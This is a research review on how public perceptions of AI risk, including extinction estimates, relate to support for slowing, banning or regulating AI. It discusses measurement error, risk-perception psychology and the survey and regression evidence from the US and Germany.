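Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The index seems to account for 24% of the variation in policy preferences and the single question for 11%, even though the underlying links are assumed to be equally strong. If studies of perceived risk use more questions than studies of extinction odds, they therefore have an advantage. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that perceived risk predicted support for both slowing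 AI and banning some kinds of it. A weaker result for a single catastrophe estimate would not by itself show that extinction matters less to people than other harms.

Noise can also make a regression attribute an effect to the wrong predictor. Suppose policy views depend only on catastrophe estimates, with a true correlation of 0.60. Worry about AI correlates at 0.50 with the estimates but has no effect of its own. With perfect measurement, a regression with both predictors would give the estimate a standardised coefficient of 0.60 and worry a coefficient of zero. If the reliability of the estimate falls to 0.40 while the other measures stay perfect, the coefficients become 0.32 and 0.20. Worry now seems to influence policy views because it contains information about people's true estimates that their stated numbers lack.

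Elsey and Moss's regression, which included worry and expected harm, faced this difficulty. If the extinction answers were noisy, its positive result for a pause is more impressive. Noise could also have hidden a modest link with support for regulation, so the uncertain result there is less informative.

### Agreement scales and the opposite error

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, can make the link between views on risk and policy look stronger than it is. Suppose a survey measured both with agree-disagree statements, and people's views on the two were unrelated. If acquiescence produced a fifth of the variation in each score, the scores would still correlate at 0.20.

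Adding more statements doesn't correct for habitual agreement if they are all worded in the same direction. Someone who habitually agrees with one will agree with the others too, which raises the index's estimated reliability. Correcting for attenuation would then enlarge a correlation that was already too high. Researchers can reverse some of the statements so that a person who agrees with everything scores near the middle. They can also use different formats for the two topics, such as a percentage for risk and a choice between named policies for policy preference.

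In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked people whether they supported the statement about extinction risk and whether they agreed with it. Support was 58% and agreement was 59%, so the choice of verb made little difference. But this doesn't rule out acquiescence, because someone inclined to say yes could do so in either version.

A percentage question has no "agree" option, so acquiescence should affect it less than an index of agree-disagree statements. Random error weakens correlations more for a single percentage than for an index. Both errors therefore tend to make general perceived risk, measured by the index, look like a better predictor of policy views than the odds of extinction, measured by the percentage. General perceived risk may be the better predictor, since it can include job losses and misuse as well as extinction, but a higher correlation alone doesn't show this.

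### Telling noise from a missing link

The obvious remedy is to ask the same people an identical extinction question again after a week or two, with no intervention in between. Two of the AI studies described so far came close. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same respondents again, but with a new format and a list of examples. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience before and after a talk about extinction, so a different answer could reflect a real change of opinion. Neither study can provide the reliability figure that the attenuation formula requires.

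Even a high correlation between two rounds would not prove that answers reflect beliefs about AI. Rounding habits are stable, and Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that the tendency to answer 50 was consistent across questions. A person who answers 50 both times because they have no idea will look perfectly reliable. Researchers could identify some of these people by asking respondents to explain their number, with "no one can know the chances" as one option, as Bruine de Bruin and Carman did with half of their sample.

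Asking several questions about the same belief would also help. Researchers might ask for the chance of extinction and of a permanent loss of human control, over two time periods, and in both percentages and odds. If the errors are independent, averaging three questions with a reliability of 0.40 each raises the reliability to 0.67, which is the basis for the middle row of the second table. De Bresser found a similar improvement for survival when he analysed all of a person's answers jointly. The stable differences between people correlated at 0.8–0.9 across the two surveys, compared with 0.5–0.7 for single answers.

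With several questions on each topic, researchers can fit a latent-variable model, which treats each answer as a mixture of an unobserved underlying belief and error specific to that question. The model estimates the correlation between the underlying belief about risk and the underlying policy view. If some of the statements are worded in the opposite direction, it can also separate a general tendency to agree from both.

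Random error can weaken an observed correlation only so much. If a large survey with reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.77 found a correlation of 0.05, correcting for attenuation would raise it only to 0.09. Even if the reliability of the extinction question were as low as 0.20, the correction would raise it only to about 0.13. A strong underlying link could therefore produce an observed correlation of 0.33 but would be unlikely to produce one of 0.05.

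## Studies of other hazards: probability, severity and the demand for regulation

If better-measured catastrophe estimates still predicted policy views only weakly, AI might not be unusual among hazards. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people want strict controls on nuclear power, pesticides, food preservatives and other hazards. The number of deaths people expect from a hazard has often been a poor predictor of whether they want such controls.

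### Dread and expected deaths

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues began this work by asking experts, students and members of two civic organisations to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including how voluntary, familiar, controllable, catastrophic and dreaded their risks were. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all nine. The students and one of the civic groups also estimated yearly deaths. They gave nuclear power the lowest estimate for an average year but rated it the riskiest of the thirty. Estimates for an average year leave out the disasters that people feared from nuclear power. However, the potential for disaster explained only part of the risk ratings, because most of the other hazards had little of it.

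Hazards that score high on one characteristic tend to score high on certain others, so the researchers used factor analysis, a method that reduces many overlapping ratings to a few dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. "Dread" combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown" combined newness, delayed harm and effects that neither the people exposed nor scientists understood well. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the original 1978 study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) and found the same two dimensions, but dread had become more important.

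*Characterizing perceived risk*, a chapter on three of these studies, also covers how much participants wanted each risk reduced and how strictly they wanted it regulated. The main result, according to Slovic's summary of the research, *Perception of risk* (1987), is that the more dread a hazard evoked, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Experts' ratings of risk, by contrast, closely followed expected yearly deaths. In a short conference paper, *Discussion*, Renn (1987) describes the perceived severity of risks as almost independent of expected losses.

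Ignorance of the death rates doesn't seem to be the main reason. In *Risk perception and credibility*, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reports that the Swedish public's average estimates of mortality from various causes were in the right order and, except for heart attacks, about the right size. Individual estimates varied enormously, however.

Two features of the psychometric studies limit what they imply about AI polls. First, their measure of dread combines emotion with judgments of how many people a hazard could kill at once and how likely an accident is to be fatal, so someone who wants strict rules for dreaded technologies may simply care about the size of the worst outcome. Second, the main analyses compared hazards using ratings averaged over all participants, so the studies can't establish that people who dread a hazard more also want it regulated more. Everyone might dread nuclear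 power more than bicycles and want it more tightly regulated, even if the people who dread nuclear power most are no keener on regulating it than anyone else.

### Sjöberg on severity and probability

In *Consequences of perceived risk* (1999), Sjöberg asked people about a mixture of everyday and potentially fatal risks. They rated some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, at least as high as fatal ones, such as getting AIDS. Their risk ratings were related mainly to probability, so by "risk" they seem to have meant mostly the chance that something would happen, while their demand for risk reduction was related mainly to the severity of the consequences. Sjöberg found the same among home insurance customers, and concluded that severity also drives attitudes to insurance and protective action.

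*Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all*, a reply to the study, argues that it contradicts an extensive literature in which both probability and severity influence protective behaviour, and perceived risk strongly predicts the desire for risk reduction. The reply attributes the conflict to peculiarities of Sjöberg's research designs. In *Consequences matter, 'risk' is marginal* (2000), Sjöberg answered that many of the works cited against him were irrelevant, and reported two new studies that supported his position.

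One feature of the design would produce his result even if people weighed probabilities perfectly. Imagine a person who wants each of these risks reduced in exact proportion to its expected loss, which is its probability times its severity (the numbers are invented):

| Risk | Yearly probability | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cold | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| A burglary | 5% | 40 | 2 |
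| A house fire | 0.3% | 2,000 | 6 |
| A deadly illness | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |

This person's demand for risk reduction rises with severity and falls with probability, even though every figure in the last column depends equally on both. This happens because the worst hazards on the list are also the rarest, and because severity varies more than probability does. The hazards in a study that includes both colds and AIDS will tend to follow the same pattern.

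Questions about extinction from AI reverse this pattern, because probability can vary far more than severity. Everyone rates the same outcome, so severity hardly varies, except where people disagree about how bad extinction would be. Probability estimates can range from one in many millions to nearly one. Sjöberg's finding may help explain why people want more done about AI than about a likelier but milder harm. But it is only weak evidence against the idea that people who think extinction is more likely will be keener on a pause.

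In a study of transport risks in Norway, the link between concern and demand for action depended on which groups were compared. Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo found that people aged 18–50 thought accidents in private transport more probable than older people did. The youngest group, aged 18–30, worried more about being injured but wanted less done to reduce the risks. Yet people who were more sensitive to risk in general demanded more action. The age pattern in Rethink Priorities' AI data was similarly misleading.

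### The affect heuristic

Slovic and other colleagues later proposed that people often judge a technology's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. People who like nuclear power, for example, tend to call it both safe and useful. People usually judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial, although actual risks and benefits probably rise together to some extent, because societies tend to forbid things that are dangerous and useless.

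*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested this explanation in two experiments. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and surfing. Half had about five seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely more on feeling and less on analysis. Across participants, the correlation between an item's rated risk and its rated benefit averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power, the figures were −0.30 and −0.07. When the researchers instead correlated each person's ratings across items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 with time pressure and −0.33 without) and only marginally significant.

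The second experiment is more relevant to surveys, because it changed what people knew. In it, 213 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Depending on the group, the paragraphs described only the risks or only the benefits, as either high or low. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the paragraph made no case for its benefits.

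Many people did not follow the average pattern. The paragraphs shifted the rating they were about in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise did not change.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of information again changed the rating they did not address:

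| Information given | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risks fell by 0.14 (predicted to rise) |

The effect is therefore fairly well established, but its explanation is less certain. Neither experiment showed that a change in feeling caused the change in the second rating. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", or may reach the second rating by reasoning. For example, a reader who learns that a technology is closely regulated and safe might infer that governments thought it worth the effort of regulating.

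People's catastrophe estimates and policy views could both partly reflect their overall opinion of AI. It would then be hard to separate the effect of expected harm from that of expected benefits, because the same opinion would shape their ratings of both.

### Probability neglect

Sunstein (2002) made the stronger claim in *Probability Neglect* that people who have intense feelings about an outcome pay little attention to its probability. He argued that this leads the public to demand regulation of frightening but very unlikely harms. In his account, probability still affects people, but much less than standard theories of rational choice imply.

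His clearest evidence was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants imagined facing a chance of either a $20 penalty or a painful but not dangerous electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median payment to avoid the penalty was $1 when its chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The median payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half, from $7 at 1% to $10 at 99%, although the shock was 99 times as likely.

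In his own experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the description of the cancer was either plain or gruesome. The average payments were as follows.

| Cancer risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
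| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and 81% with the gruesome one. Sunstein predicted a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were similar, at about $123 and $108. The answer options also made a tenfold difference hard to express. The lowest payment above zero was $25, so a student who would pay $100 to avoid the larger risk could not offer $10 for the smaller one. The experiment is better evidence that people under-react to probability in general than that vivid descriptions cause them to.

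Other studies that Sunstein reviews support the general point. In one, people would pay about the same for insurance whether the chance of a loss was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. Each participant saw only one of these numbers, and few people can judge a chance of one in a million without something to compare it with. But in another study, people who considered two reductions in the risk of serious injury, one three times as large as the other, still offered only 20% more for the larger one. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that usually doesn't. The difference in outrage affected perceived threat and the intention to act almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

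Sunstein also describes a threshold below which people tend to treat a risk as zero and do nothing about it. Once they take a risk seriously, they may pay far more to avoid it than its expected loss would justify. If that holds for AI, policy views should differ most between people who dismiss the risk of extinction and everyone else, and differ little between those who put it at 5% and those who put it at 50%.

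### When insensitivity to probability is reasonable

Some of this insensitivity may not be an error, because people with very different estimates can reasonably reach the same verdict on a policy. In the earlier illustration, where a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 and a pause is a loss of 6, anyone who puts the risk above 0.6% should support a pause that would remove the risk entirely. A poll of people who put the risk at either 1% or 50% would then show no link between their estimates and their support, even though they all weighed the probability correctly.

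Real respondents disagree about how much would be lost by pausing and how much risk a pause would remove, so their thresholds differ. Someone who thinks a pause would remove only a hundredth of the risk should support it only if they put the chance of catastrophe above 60%. In a large sample with many different thresholds, support should still rise with the estimate if people weigh probabilities, as long as people with higher estimates aren't also more pessimistic about what a pause could achieve. If support stayed flat across the whole range of estimates, that would need another explanation.

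The severity of the outcome can't justify what people paid in the shock experiment, because the shock was equally painful at 1% and 99%. A better defence is that people were paying partly to avoid the wait. Sunstein cites experiments in which the intensity of an expected shock affected people's physical arousal but its probability did not. If waiting is nearly as unpleasant with a 1% chance of a shock as with a 99% chance, $7 may be a fair price to avoid it.

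Sunstein allows that when nobody can assign a probability, it may make sense to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People who think the odds of an AI catastrophe are unknowable could support a pause on these grounds, whatever probability they give in a survey. But the rule favours a pause only if the worst outcome with a pause is better than the worst without one. Someone who fears that a rival country would build the same dangerous system anyway may think the worst outcome is the same either way.

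Some people also care about things other than expected deaths, such as whether those exposed to a risk agreed to it or whether it falls mainly on the poor. Sunstein accepts these concerns are legitimate but doubts they explain most disagreements between the public and experts. Moral objections, including the view that genetic modification of food tampers with nature, may not depend on probability at all.

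However, probability still matters for any outcome of finite severity. At odds like one in 30 million, the pause in the illustration would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely. Treating extinction as infinitely bad would justify ignoring its probability, but it would also justify any sacrifice to reduce any risk of extinction by any amount, which hardly anyone accepts.

### Predictions for surveys about AI

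If people neglected probability completely, those with higher catastrophe estimates would be no more likely to support a pause than others with the same feelings about AI. Elsey and Moss's regression, which held worry and expected harm constant, comes closest to testing this so far. It found a positive association between catastrophe estimates and support for a pause, which counts against complete neglect but is compatible with the weaker version that Sunstein defends.

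The psychometric studies imply that demand for AI regulation should follow dread more closely than expected deaths. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll fits this, since far more people wanted a federal agency for AI than thought AI was likely to cause extinction. But a proper test would have the same people rate AI and other technologies for dread, expected deaths and desired regulation, and none of the AI polls described so far did this. Testing Sjöberg's claim would require separate ratings of how likely a catastrophe was and how bad it would be, which none of those polls collected either.

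If the affect heuristic applies to AI, telling people only about medical benefits should lower their catastrophe estimates, and telling them only about dangers should lower the benefits they expect. YouGov's 2023 wording experiment nearly tested the first prediction, but the version that mentioned benefits also included the claim that the risks were overstated, and YouGov did not compare risk estimates between the versions.

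The most direct test of probability neglect would be to tell randomly assigned groups to suppose that the chance of extinction is one in ten, one in a thousand or one in a million, then ask what costs they would accept to remove the risk. Asking about costs would reveal differences that a yes-or-no question about a pause can hide. Showing some respondents all three probabilities would help to distinguish people who are indifferent to the probability from those who are unfamiliar with small numbers. None of the AI surveys described so far used this design.

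## Regression studies of perceived risk and support for slowing or banning AI

Bullock and colleagues compared people, unlike most studies of other hazards, which compared the hazards themselves. They found that Americans who saw more risk in AI were considerably more supportive of slowing it down and banning some kinds of it. This is the strongest published evidence against the claim that risk beliefs have little to do with AI policy views, but it is weaker evidence about extinction than it may seem.

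### What the survey measured

The data come from a 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. Between May and July, 1,099 US adults from several commercial survey panels answered it. The researchers recruited them to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

Bullock and colleagues combined the answers into six indexes. Most items are statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A few are yes-or-no questions, which the researchers converted to the same range.

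| Index | Items (average score in brackets where available) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.86); robots or AIs may harm me personally (4.39), people in the USA (4.94), future generations (5.07) | 0.88 |
| Support for slowing | Supports public campaigns to slow AI (4.88); supports regulation that slows it (4.90); opposes such regulation, reversed (4.60) | 0.77 |
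| Support for bans | Supports banning general AI smarter than humans (4.66), data centres big enough to train such AI (4.64), sentient AI (4.82) | 0.79 |
| Trust in government | Trusts governments' part in AI (3.09); thinks they have the power to regulate AI (4.84) and to enforce the rules effectively (4.79) | 0.64 |
| Trust in companies | Trusts AI companies; thinks developers put safety before profit; thinks they can control every version of their AI | 0.76 |
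| Trust in AI | Trusts chatbots (3.75), the language models behind them (3.99), robots (3.74), game-playing AI (4.15) | 0.90 |

Of the four risk statements, respondents agreed least with the one about extinction. Its average was slightly below the midpoint of 4, while the other three averages were above it.

### Perceived risk and policy

Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for bans. Both correlations are high for survey research. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the first report on the supplement, cites an analysis of preregistered psychology studies by which 0.41 would count as large.

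Bullock and colleagues then added predictors to the regression in steps. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised these figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

In the full model, a person one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing and 0.59 higher on support for bans. On the original seven-point scales, someone who scores 5 on perceived risk will be about 0.9 points more supportive of slowing, and about 1.2 points more supportive of bans, than someone who scores 3 and is alike in trust, politics and demographics.

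Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both policies in a model that also included trust and political orientation, which suggests that policy views are related to beliefs about harm. Political orientation had no significant association with support for either policy.

Elsey and Moss had already found a link in the same direction between perceived risk and support for a pause, but they recruited through Prolific. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found substantial differences between a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one. The link in the AIMS data is therefore reassuring, although those respondents also came from online panels.

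### The extinction statement

A person can score high on perceived risk without expecting extinction. Someone who strongly disagrees that AI is likely to cause extinction but strongly agrees with the three statements about harm scores (1 + 7 + 7 + 7) / 4 = 5.5, above the average of 4.56. Bullock and colleagues report results only for the whole index, so the contribution of the extinction statement alone is unknown.

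The published figures do set some limits on it. The index's correlation with support for slowing depends on the correlations of its four items, weighted by how much the answers to each one vary. Given the reported standard deviations, these combinations would all produce the observed 0.60:

| Correlation of the extinction statement with support for slowing | Average correlation needed from the three harm statements |
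|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.71 |

The last row is hard to believe, because a single survey item rarely correlates at 0.71 with an index whose reliability is only 0.77. People who agree more strongly that AI is likely to cause extinction almost certainly tend to favour slowing it.

But agreement with the extinction statement could correlate with support for slowing AI without independently affecting it. A reliability of 0.88 implies that the four risk items correlate with each other at about 0.65 on average. If only beliefs about ordinary harm affected support, and they correlated with it at 0.60, the extinction statement would still correlate with support at about 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39, because people who expect one kind of harm tend to expect the other.

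The statement is also a poor substitute for a catastrophe estimate. Respondents judge whether extinction is "likely", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 20% could both strongly disagree. Many AI researchers would disagree too, since their median estimate was 5% or 10%. The item mostly separates people who think extinction is probable from those who don't, so it is of little use for studying differences at the lower probabilities where much of the policy debate takes place.

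Bullock and colleagues could reasonably have separated extinction from the other harms. Pauketat and colleagues did so in their earlier report, keeping the three harm statements as an index of "perceived threat" and grouping extinction with doubts about humanity's ability to control powerful AI and the view that AI safety is among the world's most important issues. Their regressions used only demographics as predictors, so they don't show which index better predicts policy preferences. Bullock and colleagues had not preregistered their hypotheses, so it would be useful to know how much their results depend on the grouping.

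Anyone can check this, because Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues have made the data from their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* public. A regression could include the extinction statement and the three harm statements separately. The same respondents said whether they supported a six-month pause and how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, so the analysis could cover a specific policy as well as the general indexes. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

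There also seems to be no regression from 2025 or 2026 that uses a numerical extinction estimate to predict policy views. The closest study is Kestin and Soares's survey of a Harvard audience, which doesn't report whether people with higher estimates were more supportive of making extinction risk a global priority. Nearly all respondents agreed that it should be one, so a link would have been hard to detect.

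### Trust in government, companies and AI

Trust was the other main predictor. These are the standardised coefficients before and after Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk:

| Predictor | Slowing, without risk | Slowing, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
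| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI more were less supportive of both slowing and banning it. Trust in AI companies was associated with less support for slowing AI, but had no clear association with support for bans once the model included perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may affect policy support mainly by changing how risky people think AI is. The coefficients for trust in companies shrink when perceived risk is added, which fits that explanation, but they would also shrink if people who already think AI is dangerous distrust the companies that make it.

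The paper's abstract says that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this relationship appears only when the regression compares people who trust AI companies and AI itself equally. In the raw figures, the government index had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or banning it (−0.01), and the one question that asked directly about trust correlated negatively with both (−0.28 and −0.20). This is because people who trust governments on AI also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and those kinds of trust go with less support for restriction.

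Two of the three questions in the government index are about the government's power rather than trust in it. When Bullock and colleagues used only the direct trust question, its coefficient in the full model was just 0.08 for each policy. Support may therefore depend more on whether people think a government could enforce a restriction than on whether they trust it. That would be sensible, since an unenforceable ban would do little to reduce the risk.

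These results may also be out of date. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively. If confidence in government depends on who is in office, its relationship with policy views may well have changed since 2023.

### Fear of losing control in Germany

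*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) seems at first to contradict Bullock and colleagues. It uses telephone interviews conducted for the German federal government in June 2023 with a random sample of 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 and over. Ninety percent said there should be legal requirements for AI.

The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables with arrows leading into it. An algorithm searched for the arrows that best fitted the data without making the network too complicated. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and combined the results. They ruled out some arrows in advance, such as any leading from attitudes to age or voting intention.

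People's opinion of the European Union's planned AI law was the best predictor of their support for legal requirements, explaining 32.9% of the variance, according to the paper. Voting intention came next, at 13.4%. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable explained only 0.4%.

These percentages need some care. Cremaschi and colleagues define them as the variance in average support between groups, divided by the total variance in support. Their model's figures for the groups are:

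| View of the planned EU law | Share of sample | Support for legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

Applying the stated formula to this table gives about 4.5%, not the published 32.9%. The published percentages are probably shares of the variation that the whole network can predict, which is much smaller than the variation in people's answers. They are still useful for ranking the predictors, but they make the relationships look far stronger than they are.

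The table also shows that people who find the law too weak are barely more supportive of legal requirements than people who find it appropriate. Most of the difference in support between the groups comes from the 11% who find the law too strict. Only 23% had heard of the law, so many people probably formed their opinion of it only when asked.

Nearly everyone supports legal requirements, so fear of losing control could hardly predict who supports them, but it did predict who wanted stricter rules. Among those who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% said the planned law was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. If fear affects support for having any legal requirements only through views on the planned law's strictness, support in the model rises from about 88% among the least fearful to 91% among the most fearful.

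So the German results are compatible with the American ones. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing and banning AI, which divided their respondents much more than having some legal requirements divided Germans. In both countries, people who were more afraid of AI tended to want tougher policy on the questions that divided respondents.

Cremaschi and colleagues also fitted a separate network for people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, and grouped the dangers these people named into five themes, including jobs and loss of control. None of the themes helped predict support for legal requirements. But about 90% of this group also supported the requirements, so this is only weak evidence that the kind of risk people have in mind doesn't matter.

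### Shared scales

In the AIMS survey, all the risk and policy items were agree-disagree statements, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, could have inflated the correlations between them. One statement supports regulation that slows AI and another opposes it, so consistent answers should add up to 8 on average. They add up to 8.30, which suggests a slight tendency to agree with both. However, this average can hide larger differences between people in that tendency, and those differences inflate correlations.

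The trust items are more reassuring, because trust in AI and perceived risk correlate negatively (−0.43). "I trust chatbots" is an agree-disagree statement too, so people who agree with everything would agree both that they trust AI and that it is dangerous. If such people dominated the sample, the correlation would be positive.

Bullock and colleagues ran a common check for bias from shared methods and found that a single factor accounted for 37% of the variation across their main variables. This is below the usual threshold of 50%, but they acknowledge that the check isn't conclusive. Anyone reanalysing the data could run a better check using the survey's three decoy questions, such as whether people had heard of "Talos Systems" in connection with AI. People who claim to recognise the decoys may also be agreeing carelessly elsewhere, so it would be useful to test whether the link with policy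 holds without them.

Another remedy is a conjoint experiment, in which respondents evaluate policy packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran one in seven countries for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and personally consequential. A tendency to agree with everything can't easily produce that pattern. But to measure perceived risk, Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society, which is even further from an extinction estimate than the AIMS index.

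### Which way the influence runs

Respondents to the AIMS supplement and the German survey were each questioned only once, so a correlation between perceived risk and policy support in these data could arise in either direction. People who think AI is dangerous may come to want it restricted. Alternatively, someone who wants to ban sentient AI because they think creating it would be wrong may say yes when asked whether AI could harm future generations, partly to justify the ban. A regression with risk as the predictor and policy support as the outcome will give a positive coefficient in either case, because the researcher chooses which variable is the predictor.

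A third possibility is that a general attitude to AI drives both answers, as the affect heuristic suggests. If that attitude correlated at 0.80 with perceived risk and 0.75 with support for slowing AI, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 between them, which is what Bullock and colleagues observed.

Controlling for trust in AI deals with part of this problem, since trust presumably partly reflects the general attitude. With all the controls, the figure for slowing fell only from 0.60 to 0.49, and the figure for bans from 0.64 to 0.59. If the trust questions captured the general attitude perfectly, it could not explain the associations that remain. But four questions about trusting chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI probably don't capture everything people feel about AI, and the measure of perceived risk would reflect some of what they miss.

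## Survey evidence on jobs, misuse and other harms short of extinction

The AIMS risk index combined extinction with other harms, so its strong link with support for slowing AI can't show which harms people had in mind. When people are asked about each harm separately, more of them worry about many of the other harms than about extinction. But a very common worry can be just as common among people who don't want AI restricted as among those who do.

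### Rankings of concerns

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 US adults on 9–13 October 2026 how much risk there was of various outcomes as AI grows. The Pulse of NH gives the shares who answered "high risk":

| Outcome | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
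| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Some people may call a risk "high" because the outcome would be terrible, even if they think it improbable. That should push extinction up the ranking, yet it still ranked well below the other risks.

The ranking of the more ordinary harms varies between polls. Davis (2025), *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs*, reports that job loss was not the top concern in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults. According to eWeek's *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss*, 77% of them feared AI could be used to incite political chaos, about 66% thought people might trade human relationships for AI companions, and 61% worried about the strain on electricity. *What worries people about AI*, by the polling company Verasight, also reports more concern about jobs (about 82%) than about relationships with AI (67%). But the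 Seismic Foundation's survey of 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries apparently found the opposite. A commentator's summary of it, The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*, ranks the loss of love above the loss of livelihoods. Differences in wording and in the countries surveyed could easily explain this.

With open-ended questions, researchers don't have to choose which harms to list. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 Americans, and two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons for calling it unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Jobs were not among them, though a question about safety probably steers people away from that subject.

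Harm to children may matter more for policy than these rankings suggest. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans had conflicting views about AI and jobs but shared a concern about its effect on the youngest generation. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that respondents to a survey by the AI developer Anthropic most wanted government action on privacy, child safety and companies' liability for harm. Asking people where government should act measures their policy preferences more directly than asking what worries them.

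"Job worry" also covers several beliefs. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over twenty years. Fewer people, 53%, feared that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Konduparty (2026). A person can expect national job losses but feel personally secure, and the two beliefs might affect support for slowing AI differently.

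Pew's figures are also weak evidence that job fears may not drive overall concern about AI. The share who expected fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, but the share more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

### The CBS News poll of September 2026

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. CBS News reports that, in answer to separate questions, most Americans said they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Someone who fears misuse might be content with limits on who can use a powerful model, and has less reason than someone who fears the model itself to want to stop developers from building it.

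Concern about jobs was also widespread, and was especially high among people who thought the government should restrict AI. They outnumbered those who wanted the government to promote it. In March, CBS News (2026) had reported the same link in a separate sample, where people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want it restricted.

Neither result controls for other concerns, however. In the September poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. They may want restrictions because of jobs, because they expect several kinds of harm, or because they dislike AI in general. Distrust of AI companies could also contribute, since people tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

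CBS News says that views did not closely follow age or partisanship. If so, neither can explain much of the link between job worry and support for restriction, because it would have to be related to both.

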